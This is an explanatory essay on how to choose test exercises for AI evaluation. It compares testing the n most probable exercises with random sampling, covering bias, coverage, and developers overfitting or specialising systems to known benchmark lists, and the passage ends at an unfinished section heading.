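# Predictable test sets: why scores on the n most probable exercises mislead, and what random sampling changes

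## What is a test on a sample of exercises meant to estimate?

AI evaluation measures how well an artificial intelligence system does a job. The job nearly always contains more cases than anyone can try. For example, a translation program will have to translate sentences that nobody has written yet, and a customer assistant will get questions its makers never thought of. Evaluators therefore pick a limited number of exercises, which are single problems, questions or tasks that they can give to a system and score. They use the system's average score on these exercises to estimate how well it would do on the whole job.

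One simple way to choose the exercises is to rank them by how often they come up in use and take the most common ones, as many as the budget allows. The result is a top-n test, where n is the number of exercises. This rule is attractive because no other n exercises make up a larger part of the use. In *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how AI researchers test their systems, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2016) nevertheless called it naive and preferred to draw exercises at random. His argument is only a few sentences long, and checking it requires some notation.

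### The pool, the score and the average

The pool, M, is the set of all exercises a test could include. A system π attempts an exercise μ from the pool and gets a score R(π, μ), which might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a number of points, or a sum of money. Each such attempt is called a run.

Two runs of the same exercise can end in different scores. Hernández-Orallo traces the variation to the system, the problem or the measurement. For example, a language model picks its words partly at random, a card game deals a new hand each time, and a human grader may be stricter on some days than on others. An assistant that handles a certain request properly seven times in ten will score either 0 or 1 on any one run, so a single run is weak evidence of how well it handles that request. The more useful number is its expected score, E[R(π, μ)], which is the average over indefinitely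 many runs of that exercise, in this case 0.7. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses the same set-up and gives a maze as an example. If the system scores 1 for reaching the goal within the time limit and 0 otherwise, its expected score is its success rate on that maze.

Average performance, Φ, puts the expected scores together:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], with the sum running over every exercise μ in M.

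Here p is the exercise distribution, which gives every exercise a weight so that the weights add up to 1. Worst-case performance is the lowest expected score on any exercise in the pool, and best-case performance is the highest. Neither depends on p, so one very rare exercise can determine either one.

An average like this makes sense only if the scores on different exercises share a scale. If scores range from 0 to 1 on one exercise and from 0 to 10,000 on another, the second exercise will largely determine the average. Hernández-Orallo accepts this imbalance when the scores are in the same unit, such as euros, but otherwise wants evaluators to normalise them first.

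### Where the weights come from

In the most literal reading, p(μ) is how often exercise μ comes up, as a share of all use. A company that logs its customers' requests can calculate this by counting the requests of each kind.

As Burden points out, the evaluator may deliberately weight instances by importance instead of frequency alone. A question about the safe dose of a medicine might be one request in a hundred thousand and still deserve much more weight than its frequency gives it. Φ is then an average weighted by importance, and whoever quotes it ought to state whose judgement of importance set the weights.

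A third source is a problem generator, a program that produces exercises at random, for example from a grammar. Hernández-Orallo considers this approach general and elegant because writing the generator defines both M and p. The pool M contains every exercise the program can produce, and the weight p of an exercise is the probability that the program produces it. However, generators easily produce unrealistic "Frankenstein problems" that no user would ever bring, and these are hard to rule out.

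Finally, p can come from theory. The standard example is the universal distribution of algorithmic information theory, which gives exercises with some pattern more weight than exercises without any short description (roughly, random strings). Hernández-Orallo uses it to answer the "no free lunch" theorems. According to these theorems, if the pool contains all possible problems and the weights ignore any structure in them, no method beats any other on average. Every system would then have the same Φ, and testing would be pointless. Hernández-Orallo replies that such weights are implausible for real-world problems, because a problem and its exact opposite are rarely equally likely. The reply seems right, but it also means that any ranking of systems by Φ depends on the choice of p.

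Often nobody writes p down. Machine learning researchers commonly test a new method on ten or twenty datasets they choose from the UCI repository, a large public collection. In the slides of a lecture on which the survey is based, Hernández-Orallo (2014) described p in that case as "changing and arbitrary". Researchers who choose the exercises for their own method may, without any dishonesty, report results closer to best-case performance than to an average.

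### An assistant with 10,000 kinds of request

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 kinds of request, each counted as one exercise, and the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/k. Its probability is then 1/k divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, which is about 9.79. The most common kind accounts for about 10% of use, the hundredth for 0.1%, and the last for 0.001%.

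The covered share of a test, C, is the sum of the probabilities of its exercises. C has the following values for top-n tests on this pool.

| Exercises in the test (n) | Covered share if probability is proportional to 1/k | Covered share if all kinds are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 53% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The 1/k pattern is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy, and the frequencies of requests to a real assistant could fall faster or more slowly. The pattern includes a few very common exercises, which make top-n tests tempting, and many rare ones that together account for a large share of requests.

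Now give the assistant some scores. Say its expected score is 0.9 on each of the 100 most common kinds of request and 0.5 on each of the other 9,900. With the 1/k weights, Φ is 0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.5, or about 0.71. With equal weights it is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.50. The assistant, the pool and the answers are identical in both calculations. (Worst-case performance is 0.5 and best-case performance 0.9 either way.)

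Burden objects to average scores partly because a score that moves by 21 points when only the weights on the exercises change is hard to call a property of the assistant. A success rate of 80% may come from a test full of trivially easy exercises. Burden would prefer that evaluators infer a capability, such as the largest maze a system can reliably solve, because that figure should stay the same when the mix of easy and hard mazes changes. This is probably the better aim for understanding a system, but Burden concedes that it is harder, since it requires a good account of what makes one exercise more demanding than another. For most of what people ask of an assistant, no such account is available.

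Burden also holds that evaluation is for prediction, since declaring a system fit for purpose means forecasting how it will do on future cases. A buyer who knows roughly what those cases will be, and wants to know how often the assistant will get them right, is asking for Φ under the p that describes those cases. The dependence on p is harmless there, but if the buyer's use differs from the one behind the published figure, even a perfect estimate of the published Φ is an estimate of the wrong quantity for that buyer.

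### From a benchmark to a test

M, p and a scoring rule define a benchmark, which fixes the value of Φ for every system before anyone runs a test. A test estimates that value using n exercises. Hernández-Orallo insists on distinguishing the two because many faults attributed to benchmarks lie in how someone drew a test from them. Two evaluators can agree on what the assistant's users ask and how much each request matters, and still disagree about which 100 requests to try.

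The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has since published guidance with a similar distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". According to a summary by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. "Benchmark" there means the fixed set of questions, which in Hernández-Orallo's terms is the test. Φ is much closer to generalized accuracy.

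Hernández-Orallo first presented the argument about choosing the n exercises in September 2014, at a summer school of the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence in A Coruña. The survey grew out of that lecture, and its current text dates from August 2016. According to a note on its front page, a journal article, Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, has largely superseded it. The lecture slides and the survey contain the same three claims, which are given below in the survey's wording.

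- Sorting the pool by p and taking the first n exercises is "highly predictable", and systems "will surely specialise on the first n exercises". (To specialise is to build or tune a system for particular exercises instead of for the whole pool.)
- The procedure is "not very meaningful" when scores vary from run to run or the scoring is unreliable. Evaluators may have to repeat runs, and must then decide whether to spend the budget on more exercises or on more repetitions.
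- Random sampling with probabilities p "seems to be a more reasonable alternative". Where scores vary, the sampling can be with replacement, which means that an exercise can come up more than once.

These claims need different kinds of support. Whether developers specialise is a question about their behaviour, and "surely" is a strong word for a passage without measurements. The problem with variable scores is statistical, and arithmetic can settle most of it. Hernández-Orallo is cautious about random sampling, and immediately adds that drawing in proportion to p is generally not the best way to approximate Φ.

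### Bias, variance and standard error

Hernández-Orallo says the goal of a test is to reduce the variance of the measurement for a given n. This leaves out bias, the other source of error in an estimate.

If an evaluator repeated the entire test many times, choosing n exercises by the same rule and running the system afresh each time, the resulting average scores would usually differ. Their variance is the average squared distance of these results from their mean. The standard error is the square root of the variance. It is in the same units as the score and gives the typical distance between one result and the mean. Bias is the distance between that mean and Φ. The average squared error of the test, measured from Φ, is the variance plus the square of the bias.

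When each score is 0 or 1, lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU, 2025) give the estimated standard error as the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the average score in the test and the n questions are independent draws. If an evaluator draws 100 requests at random with probabilities p and runs the assistant with a Φ of 0.71 once on each, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points. If the observed score were exactly 71%, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors on either side, from roughly 62% to 80%. With 400 requests the standard error falls to 2.3 points, because halving it takes four times as many draws.

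Bias does not shrink in this way. If the rule for choosing exercises favours some of them and nobody corrects for it, a larger test narrows the confidence interval but leaves the bias in place. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a common case: once an assistant is in use, conversations often reach human graders because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. The paper demonstrates the problem on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models in which users graded every response. As the number of sampled conversations grew, the bias persisted and the nominal 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The paper recommends a probability sample, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

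In a top-n test, most exercises have no chance of being selected. If the system always gets the same score on the same exercise, the test also has zero variance at any n, because every repetition uses the same list. Judged by variance alone, no test could be better, but any error in its estimate is bias.

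## Why test on the most probable exercises, and what does that leave out?

The main argument for a top-n test is coverage. Swapping an exercise on the list for one off it cannot raise the covered share C, because the replacement is at most equally probable. In the assistant example, the top 100 kinds of request cover 53% of use, while 100 kinds picked uniformly at random would cover 1% on average.

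The rule also leaves little to chance or to the evaluator's choice. A random draw can be unrepresentative, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the evaluator drew once or ten times and kept the most favorable result. Anyone who has p can rebuild a top-n list and check it. In practice, p is often estimated from a log, so chance can still affect the list. In 100,000 requests to the assistant, the 100th and 101st most probable kinds should appear about 102 and 101 times, and chance alone shifts such counts by about 10. Two logs will therefore give slightly different lists, but this reduces coverage only slightly because exercises near the cut-off have almost the same probability.

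Evaluators still choose this way. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, covers the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it takes the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. The reasoning is the same, although *GDPval* weights by money instead of frequency and uses the rule to select occupations, not the individual tasks within them.

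Government statisticians have used this method, which they call cut-off sampling, for much longer. *Item selection in the Consumer Price Index*, an article on how statistical offices choose which prices to track, reports that the usual practice in the Netherlands and many other countries comes close to it. The offices deliberately leave out a large part of the goods, usually those on which people spend least. The article accepts that this biases the index and examines whether probability sampling would give a smaller average squared error. It might not, because a slightly biased figure with no variance can have a smaller error than an unbiased one that varies a lot. According to *Sampling*, a chapter of the IMF's guidance on price indices, bias is likely to be a much greater problem than sampling error for consumer prices.

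### Testing by operational profile

Software engineering has a similar but stronger method than the top-n test. John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs in the 1970s, promoted testing guided by an operational profile, a complete list of a product's operations (major tasks such as forwarding a fax call) with the probability of each. His practical reason, given in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993), was that if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will have had the most testing, and the product will be about as reliable as that amount of testing could make it.

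Musa's procedure is closer to sampling than to a top-n test. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article for software testers, he works through a call-forwarding product adapted from an AT&T project. The team had 500 test cases and allocated 85 of them (17%) to the fax operation. Testers then picked the specific cases within each operation with equal probability. In load tests, which run many cases at once, they chose operations at random according to the profile. They also adjusted the frequencies for critical operations, so a rare but dangerous one could be tested more often than its share of use would dictate.

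Rare operations can still go untested. An operation that makes up 0.1% of use would get half a test case out of 500, so someone has to decide whether to round up. But the method doesn't restrict testing to the most common operations.

Musa's testers also had a different aim, which was to find faults to repair. It makes sense to start where a fault would affect the most users, and it does no harm if the developers know which operations those are. A top-n score, by contrast, is supposed to describe the entire pool, including the exercises nobody tried.

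Musa reports that after AT&T applied the wider method to a telephone switching system, customer-reported problems fell by a factor of ten and development time by 30%. The figures come from comparing releases of one product, Musa taught courses in the method, and the method included reliability targets as well as test selection. This is decent evidence that planning around use helps developers, but it hardly bears on how to estimate Φ.

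### The size of the error

Suppose nobody has tuned the system to the list, and the evaluator knows the system's expected score on every listed exercise. Let S be the average of these scores, with each exercise weighted by p. Let T be the same kind of average over all the exercises off the list. The list accounts for a share C of use and the rest for 1 − C, so

Φ = C · S + (1 − C) · T.

Subtracting this from S gives the error of the test:

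S − Φ = (1 − C)(S − T).

The error is the omitted share, 1 − C, times the gap between the average scores on the tested and omitted exercises. If scores run from 0 to 1, the gap is at most 1, so the error is at most 1 − C in either direction.

Suppose the top 100 kinds of request make up 53% of all requests, and the assistant scores 90% on each of them and 60% on each of the others. Its score on the top-100 test is 90%, but its true score is 0.53 × 90% + 0.47 × 60%, or about 76%. The test score is 14 points too high, which is more than three times the standard error of a random sample of the same size.

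The evaluator sees only the 0.90. Without knowing T, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the evaluator can tell only that Φ is between 0.48 and 0.95. The test score could therefore underrate the assistant by at most 5 points but overrate it by as much as 42. The range is lopsided because a system that scores high on the list has little room to do better on other exercises.

Coverage alone guarantees an error below 0.05 only if C exceeds 0.95, which takes about 6,100 of the 10,000 exercises, too many for a short test. If the evaluator has good reason to believe that S and T differ by no more than 0.3, about 2,000 exercises are enough, and if they differ by no more than 0.1, about 75 are. Evidence for such a limit has to come from outside the test, because the test contains no exercise from the omitted part.

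The formula also requires the evaluator to weight the listed exercises by p. In describing the rule, Hernández-Orallo does not specify how to average the scores, and a plain average would add a second error that testing more exercises would not remove. In the example, a plain average over all 10,000 exercises would be 0.60 instead of 0.76.

### When coverage is enough

The top-n test is sound when p is concentrated on few exercises. If the probability of the assistant's k-th kind of request were proportional to 1/k² instead of 1/k, the 12 most probable exercises would cover 95% of use, and the top 100 would cover 99.4%. A top-100 test would then be off by at most 0.6 points, however the assistant did on the other 9,900 kinds. A machine that nearly always receives one of a dozen standard commands might have a similarly concentrated p.

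At the other extreme, if all the exercises are equally likely, every list of 100 is a top-100 list. The test then depends on how ties are broken, for example by alphabetical order or by the order of rows in a database. The list covers 1% of use, and the bound on the error is 99 points. When p is nearly flat, a ranking exists, but it depends on differences in probability that are too small to matter to any user and probably too small to estimate.

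When p is concentrated, the top-n test is accurate, but its score can still be useless. An extreme case is the mathematical definition of machine intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It averages a system's performance over environments, which are small artificial worlds where the system acts and receives rewards. Simpler environments get more weight. If the shortest program that produces an environment is K bits long, the environment's weight is 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight.

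Hernández Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, objected that most of the score would then come from very simple environments. By their count, the 256 environments with K of 8 or less hold 0.996 of the probability. (This figure is the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/256. The actual share depends on the programming language in which one measures K.)

By the formula, a test on those 256 environments would have an error below half a percentage point. But a system that did perfectly in them and failed everywhere else would have a Φ of at least 0.996, while a system that never failed would have a Φ of 1. A more accurate estimate of Φ does not help, because the problem is in p. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did not want to make the weights more even or limit difficulty in advance, since they assumed no knowledge of the system under test, so they proposed an adaptive test.

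### Are common exercises easier?

For a pool between these extremes, a good deal depends on the gap S − T, and only measurement can settle its size.

An older experiment on image recognition shows how much choosing the top-ranked items can matter. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gathered candidate images from the photo site Flickr and showed each one to at least ten paid workers. An image's selection frequency was the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. The team assembled three sets of ten images per class, using a different rule for each set, and compared models' accuracy on these sets with their accuracy on the original test images.

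| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Sample from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most frequently selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All the images came from the same source, and the researchers checked the labels in every set. The choice of rule alone changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few models of similar accuracy. However, selection frequency measures how readily people agree on what a picture shows, not how often something is used, so the experiment is only an analogy to a top-n test.

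The rankings barely changed. The model with the highest accuracy on the original images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% on the matched set but still ranked third, and AlexNet stayed 64th. Accuracy on each of the three new sets was close to a linear function of accuracy on the original images. Recht and colleagues proposed a simple explanation of how this could happen, in which each image has one level of difficulty and each system has one level of skill. If that were generally true, a top-n test would still rank systems correctly despite giving the wrong scores, which would be enough for many users of benchmarks.

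In early work on language models, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better when the task, or the correct answer, is common there. GPT-4 translated sentences into the most common form of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare form with 23%. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. The tasks in each pair were about equally complex, and nobody had designed GPT-4 to fail at the rare variants.

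A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found a smaller gap when they tested OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy was similar on the common and rare variants of five tasks, partly because of a ceiling effect. When they made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. The probability of the answer also still mattered, with o1's accuracy at decoding a simple cipher ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

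These models are now outdated, but researchers repeated the comparison on newer ones in 2026, with very uneven results. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests whether models assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, first with common words and then with very rare ones. Seven open-weight base models lost only 0.6 to 2.6 points of accuracy on the rare set, where a typical word occurs about once in 14 million words of text, roughly 160 times less often than one in the common set. If a list covered 53% of use, a gap of 2.6 points would make the test score off by 1.2 points. The losses were larger where the model had to know something about the particular word, such as whether a verb takes an object. On word forms and agreement, the median change in accuracy was slightly positive.

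Knowledge of facts depends more on popularity. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities into three groups by popularity, measured by the number of statements about each in the Wikidata database, and compared what models know about them. GPT-5.4's recall (the share of the reference facts it produced) was 0.242 for the least popular group, 0.285 for the middle one and 0.387 for the most popular, which is the top 5% of entities. Its precision (the share of its statements that were correct) varied only between 0.745 and 0.792. A test on famous entities would therefore greatly overstate how much GPT-5.4 knows, though it would give a fair idea of how often it is right.

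The widest gaps are in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems, all of which the top models solved in Python or JavaScript. In five obscure programming languages, even the best combination of model and prompting method solved only 11%, and in some languages almost nothing. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands.

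The gap also depends on the tools a system has. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tests six coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files and run programs before submitting an answer. GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, now solved 99.7% of the problems. For Brainfuck, it often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, which turns a rare exercise into a common one. When the researchers forbade this, it solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79.

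The agents' ranking changed when they were tested on unfamiliar languages. The table compares their scores with those on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test made of real problems from widely used Python projects.

| Agent | SWE-Bench Verified | Mean over four obscure languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 78.2% | 99.7% |
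| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |

The two columns contain different kinds of task, so the difference between them doesn't cleanly measure S − T. But they do show that a single skill level per system is too simple a description here. A training experiment in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) suggests one way such differences can arise. Models of all sizes learned tasks that were frequent in the training data along nearly the same curve, but smaller models stopped improving earlier on rare tasks. Models could therefore tie on a test of frequent tasks and still differ a lot on rare ones.

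Few buyers need Brainfuck, but Sharma and colleagues use it as a stand-in for languages absent from public text, such as a company's internal programming language. That language may even be the company's most common exercise, and a top-n test would then include it if built from the company's own logs, but not if built from everybody's use. If the table's columns were fair estimates for familiar and unfamiliar work, GPT-5.4 xhigh would be a better choice than Opus 4.6 for any buyer whose work is more than about 10% unfamiliar, because Opus 4.6 leads by 1.4 points on familiar work and trails by 12.8 on unfamiliar work.

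## What happens when systems are built for a known list of exercises?

A system can do better on common exercises than on rare ones even if its developers have never seen the test. Developers who know which exercises are on the test have a reason to widen that gap. If the test consists of the n most probable exercises, anyone who knows p can work out the list in advance.

Suppose the developer of the assistant with 10,000 kinds of request has time to fix one more kind, which would raise its expected score from 0 to 1. With the 1/k weights, the 100th most common kind makes up 0.102% of use and the 101st makes up 0.101%, so the choice between them would hardly matter to users. On a top-100 test, however, only fixing the 100th kind would raise the score, by 0.19 points if the evaluator weights the listed exercises by p and by a full point if the evaluator takes a plain average.

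The unlisted kinds of request make up 47% of use, but a developer whose bonus depends on the test score gains nothing by working on them. If the bonus depended on Φ, fixing any kind of request would raise it in proportion to that kind's probability. A plain average also distorts priorities within the list, because it counts the 100th kind as much as the first, which is 100 times as common.

### A specialist and a generalist

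Suppose one developer follows this incentive fully and builds a specialist that solves the top 100 kinds of request every time and no others. Another builds a generalist with an expected score of 0.8 on every kind.

| System | Score on the top-100 test | Φ if probability is proportional to 1/k | Φ if all kinds are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Generalist | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

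The specialist is 20 points ahead on the test but 27 points behind in use, or 79 points behind if all kinds of exercise are equally likely. With the 1/k weights, its test score is 47 points higher than its score in use, which is the largest error possible with this list.

Few real systems would fail at everything their developers had not prepared them for. If the specialist also solved 57% of the unlisted requests, it would be about as good as the generalist. If it solved more than that, the test would still overrate it but would rank the two correctly. So preparing for the list reverses a ranking only if the system is bad enough at everything else.

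Preparing for known exercises can also make a system worse at the others. Pelletier, Sutcliffe and Suttner (2002), in *The Development of CASC*, describe how this happens in automated theorem proving, where programs search for proofs of logical statements. A new technique often makes the program use more time or memory on every problem but helps with only some of them. If those are the test problems, the researchers see an impressive improvement, although the program may have become worse overall.

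### From stored answers to the choice of method

In the crudest form of specialisation, which Hernández-Orallo calls the "big switch", the system identifies the exercise and returns a solution its makers stored for it. For the assistant, this could be a table of 100 requests with a good reply to each. This works only if the list is public and fairly short.

Developers can also exploit something that all the listed exercises have in common. CASC, an annual competition for theorem-proving programs, has divisions in which every problem is a true theorem. A program that immediately answered "yes" to every problem would always be right, a tactic Pelletier and colleagues call the "winning strategy". The organisers guard against it by also giving the programs statements that are not theorems.

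A less obvious form is tuning. Most systems have settings, and a developer can try many combinations and keep the one that scores highest on the test. The system still works through each exercise instead of looking up a stored answer, but its settings were chosen to suit these exercises.

A dispute over processor tests shows how hard this can be to spot from outside. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes SPEC CPU 2017, a set of 43 programs that manufacturers run to show how fast their machines are. Manufacturers supply their own compilers, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. In a note on one published result, SPEC (2023) ruled that the compiler had specifically sped up one test program by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". The compiler still translated the program and the processor still ran it, but the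 transformation was of little use for other software. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* reports that SPEC added such notes to about 2,600 results for Intel processors. SPEC CPU 2017 is a known list, which is enough for this kind of specialisation, but it is not strictly a top-n test because nobody ranked all software by use to choose the programs.

The subtlest form of fitting to a known test is in the choice of method. Researchers read which approaches did well on a dataset, build on those and drop the rest. After some years the surviving methods suit that dataset, even if every team kept its test data strictly separate from its training data. *Clever Methods of Overfitting* (Langford, 2005) lists this under "old datasets", one of eleven ways researchers end up overstating performance. In Langford's view, keeping the test examples secret slows the process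 but does not stop it, because researchers can still see from the published scores which methods work.

Another entry on the list, "overfitting by review", needs no tuning at all. Ten people submit papers to a conference, and the reviewers accept the one with the best result. Suppose the ten methods are equally good over the whole pool, but their scores on the 100 listed exercises scatter independently around the true value with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The best of the ten will then score about 7 points too high on average. (If the methods share strengths and weaknesses, their scores scatter less independently and the effect is smaller.)

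*The CADE ATP System Competition*, which sets out the design of CASC-30, forbids entrants to store information about individual problems or their solutions, or to use strategies based on individual problems. Entrants who tune their systems by machine learning must ensure that the learning generalises. There is no rule against building on whatever won last year, and it is hard to imagine one, because entrants cannot forget the results they have read.

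### Why none of this needs dishonesty

A company that writes careful stored replies to its customers' 100 most frequent questions is acting sensibly. The score on those questions misleads only when somebody reads it as a measure of how the assistant handles everything else. Tuning is routine engineering, and most research proceeds by choosing methods that have worked before.

Langford admits that he has used two of the eleven methods and may have taken part in a third, and he adds that some are very hard to avoid. Hernández-Orallo considers it generally acknowledged that most systems contain what their researchers have learnt from the problem set. In that sense, such benchmarks "actually evaluate the researchers, not their systems". He gives the example of IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess, where one could say that the research team won with the help of a powerful computer.

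This is a reason not to rely on policing people's motives. If bias can enter through decisions that every participant regards as good practice, a rule against cheating will catch the big switch but miss most other sources of bias.

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) therefore treats testing as an interaction between a designer, who builds a system, and an evaluator, who runs it in a series of trials to estimate a statistic such as its expected score. The paper assumes that the designer is self-interested and wants the system with the best score even if it will do badly elsewhere. Whiteson and colleagues do not believe that researchers are really like this, and describe bias as "typically implicit and unintentional". They make the assumption because if even a self-interested designer cannot exploit the evaluation,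 honest designers no longer have to worry about their own unnoticed biases.

### Mountain Car

Whiteson and colleagues wrote about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. One standard exercise is Mountain Car, a simulation of an underpowered car that must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The system loses one point for every time step, so a faster escape means a higher score.

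Mountain Car is meant to compare learning algorithms, but researchers have studied it for so long that they know the best way to drive the car. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009), an earlier workshop paper, describes a hypothetical "learning algorithm" that drives this way from the first attempt and never changes. No algorithm could score higher, and any that had to learn would score lower. Yet this one learns nothing and would fail at almost any other task.

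Real submissions are less blatant, but they may differ from this one only in degree. A designer with a simulator can generate unlimited data and keep adjusting the learning rate, the starting values and the way the system represents its situation. Each adjustment builds into the design a little of what the system was supposed to learn. The final score then reflects both the quality of the learning algorithm and the designer's knowledge of Mountain Car, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributed. Whiteson and colleagues think the problem is worse here than in ordinary supervised learning, where a shortage of data leaves designers uncertain about what their systems will face.

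Knowing the exercise in advance can also make a useful ability worthless to the designer. Tile coding divides the range of each observation, such as the car's position in Mountain Car, into tiles and learns a value for each. In the ordinary version, the designer must specify the range in advance, while an adaptive version finds it during the run. If Mountain Car is the only exercise, the adaptive version has no advantage, because the designer can find the range by experiment and enter it.

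To show the difference, Whiteson and colleagues created random variations of Mountain Car and two other standard exercises, with the observations stretched, shifted or otherwise distorted. They compared three kinds of system:

- the adaptive version;
- an ordinary version with one fixed range wide enough for every variation;
- a "cheater" that received the correct range each time.

They tried 3,024 configurations of each kind on 25 variations, then ran the best ones on 100 new variations. The adaptive version did significantly better than the fixed one on all three exercises and roughly matched the cheater. The researchers say they designed the variations to favour the adaptive version, so the result is no reason to prefer it in general. It does show that a fixed exercise can hide an advantage that is clear on varied ones.

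Later work with neural networks found a similar problem. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2018) reports that the same agents and learning algorithms could perform very differently in tests even when all had earned optimal rewards in training. The usual ways of adding randomness did not necessarily prevent this or even reveal it.

### Fitting and overfitting

Whiteson and colleagues define evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation but not on the target distribution, the range of conditions the evaluation is supposed to represent. In Hernández-Orallo's notation, the target distribution is the pool M with the weights p. The assistant that solves only the top 100 kinds of request clearly overfits in this sense.

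They distinguish this from fitting, which means adapting a system to the target distribution even if it then performs worse on everything outside it. A helicopter controller built for one region's winds may be useless elsewhere, which isn't a fault if nobody will fly it elsewhere. By these definitions, fitting is always desirable and overfitting always undesirable. The definitions do not settle how wide the target should be, so a developer accused of overfitting can always reply that the target was narrow. That reply is worth little unless somebody wrote the target down before the test.

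The idea grew out of an argument about bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins as possible. Emanuel Falkenauer had published five open problems for testing bin-packing methods, with conjectures that the best known packings were optimal. Gent (1998), in *Heuristic Solution of Open Bin Packing Problems*, solved all five by hand or with very simple methods, disproving four of the conjectures and proving the fifth. Gent concluded that the problems were too easy and that benchmarks should be hard.

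Falkenauer (1998), in *On method overfitting*, agreed that benchmarks should be hard but thought it more important that methods be useful for more than beating a particular benchmark. Falkenauer argued that concentrating on one set of problems easily leads to publications of limited general use. Falkenauer had a stake in the argument, because Gent had just solved Falkenauer's problems, but Whiteson and colleagues credit it as the first statement of the problem they study. Gent (1999), in *A Response to "On method overfitting"*, answered that general methods can be overfitted to benchmarks too. That seems right, and it matters for AI systems sold as general-purpose. Even if a system can attempt any exercise in the pool, its score may still come from preparation for the 100 that count.

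### When preparing for the list is legitimate

If a list covers 99% of real use, tuning a system to it is mostly appropriate. A system that solved the whole list and nothing else would have a Φ of 0.99, and any system that fails more than 1% of the time would score lower. For a machine with a dozen standard commands, hardwiring the responses may be the best design, provided the weights do not understate the importance of a rare but vital command, such as an emergency stop.

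Such a figure is easy to get wrong, however, because one exercise in a test often stands for many situations. "How do I reset my password?" might stand for every customer who has lost access to an account, including those who write "locked out again" or describe the problem over three paragraphs. Suppose a list contains one wording for each kind of request. Together the kinds cover 99% of use, but each wording accounts for only 2% of the requests of its kind. An assistant that had memorised only these wordings would score 1.00 on the test and handle about 2% of real requests.

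Strictly speaking, the evaluator has miscalculated the share of use that the list covers. If the system responds only to exact wordings, each wording is a separate exercise, and the list covers 2% of use, not 99%. The 99% figure is justified only if success on one wording implies success on the others. That is usually a reasonable assumption about a human clerk, but it is false for a system built with the big switch.

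To draw this line in practice, SPEC (2020) requires that any method for speeding up the benchmark programs also improve performance for a class of programs larger than the benchmark suites, and that the vendor recommend the method for such a class. The rules also forbid compiler settings that mention the names of a benchmark's source files, variables or subroutines, which would be an easy way to build a big switch. SPEC concedes that a legitimate optimisation that happens to help the benchmarks is sometimes hard to distinguish from one that exclusively targets them. An evaluator of the assistant could similarly check whether a change that improved the password exercise also helps customers who word the question differently, which requires exercises from outside the list.

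### Is "surely" too strong?

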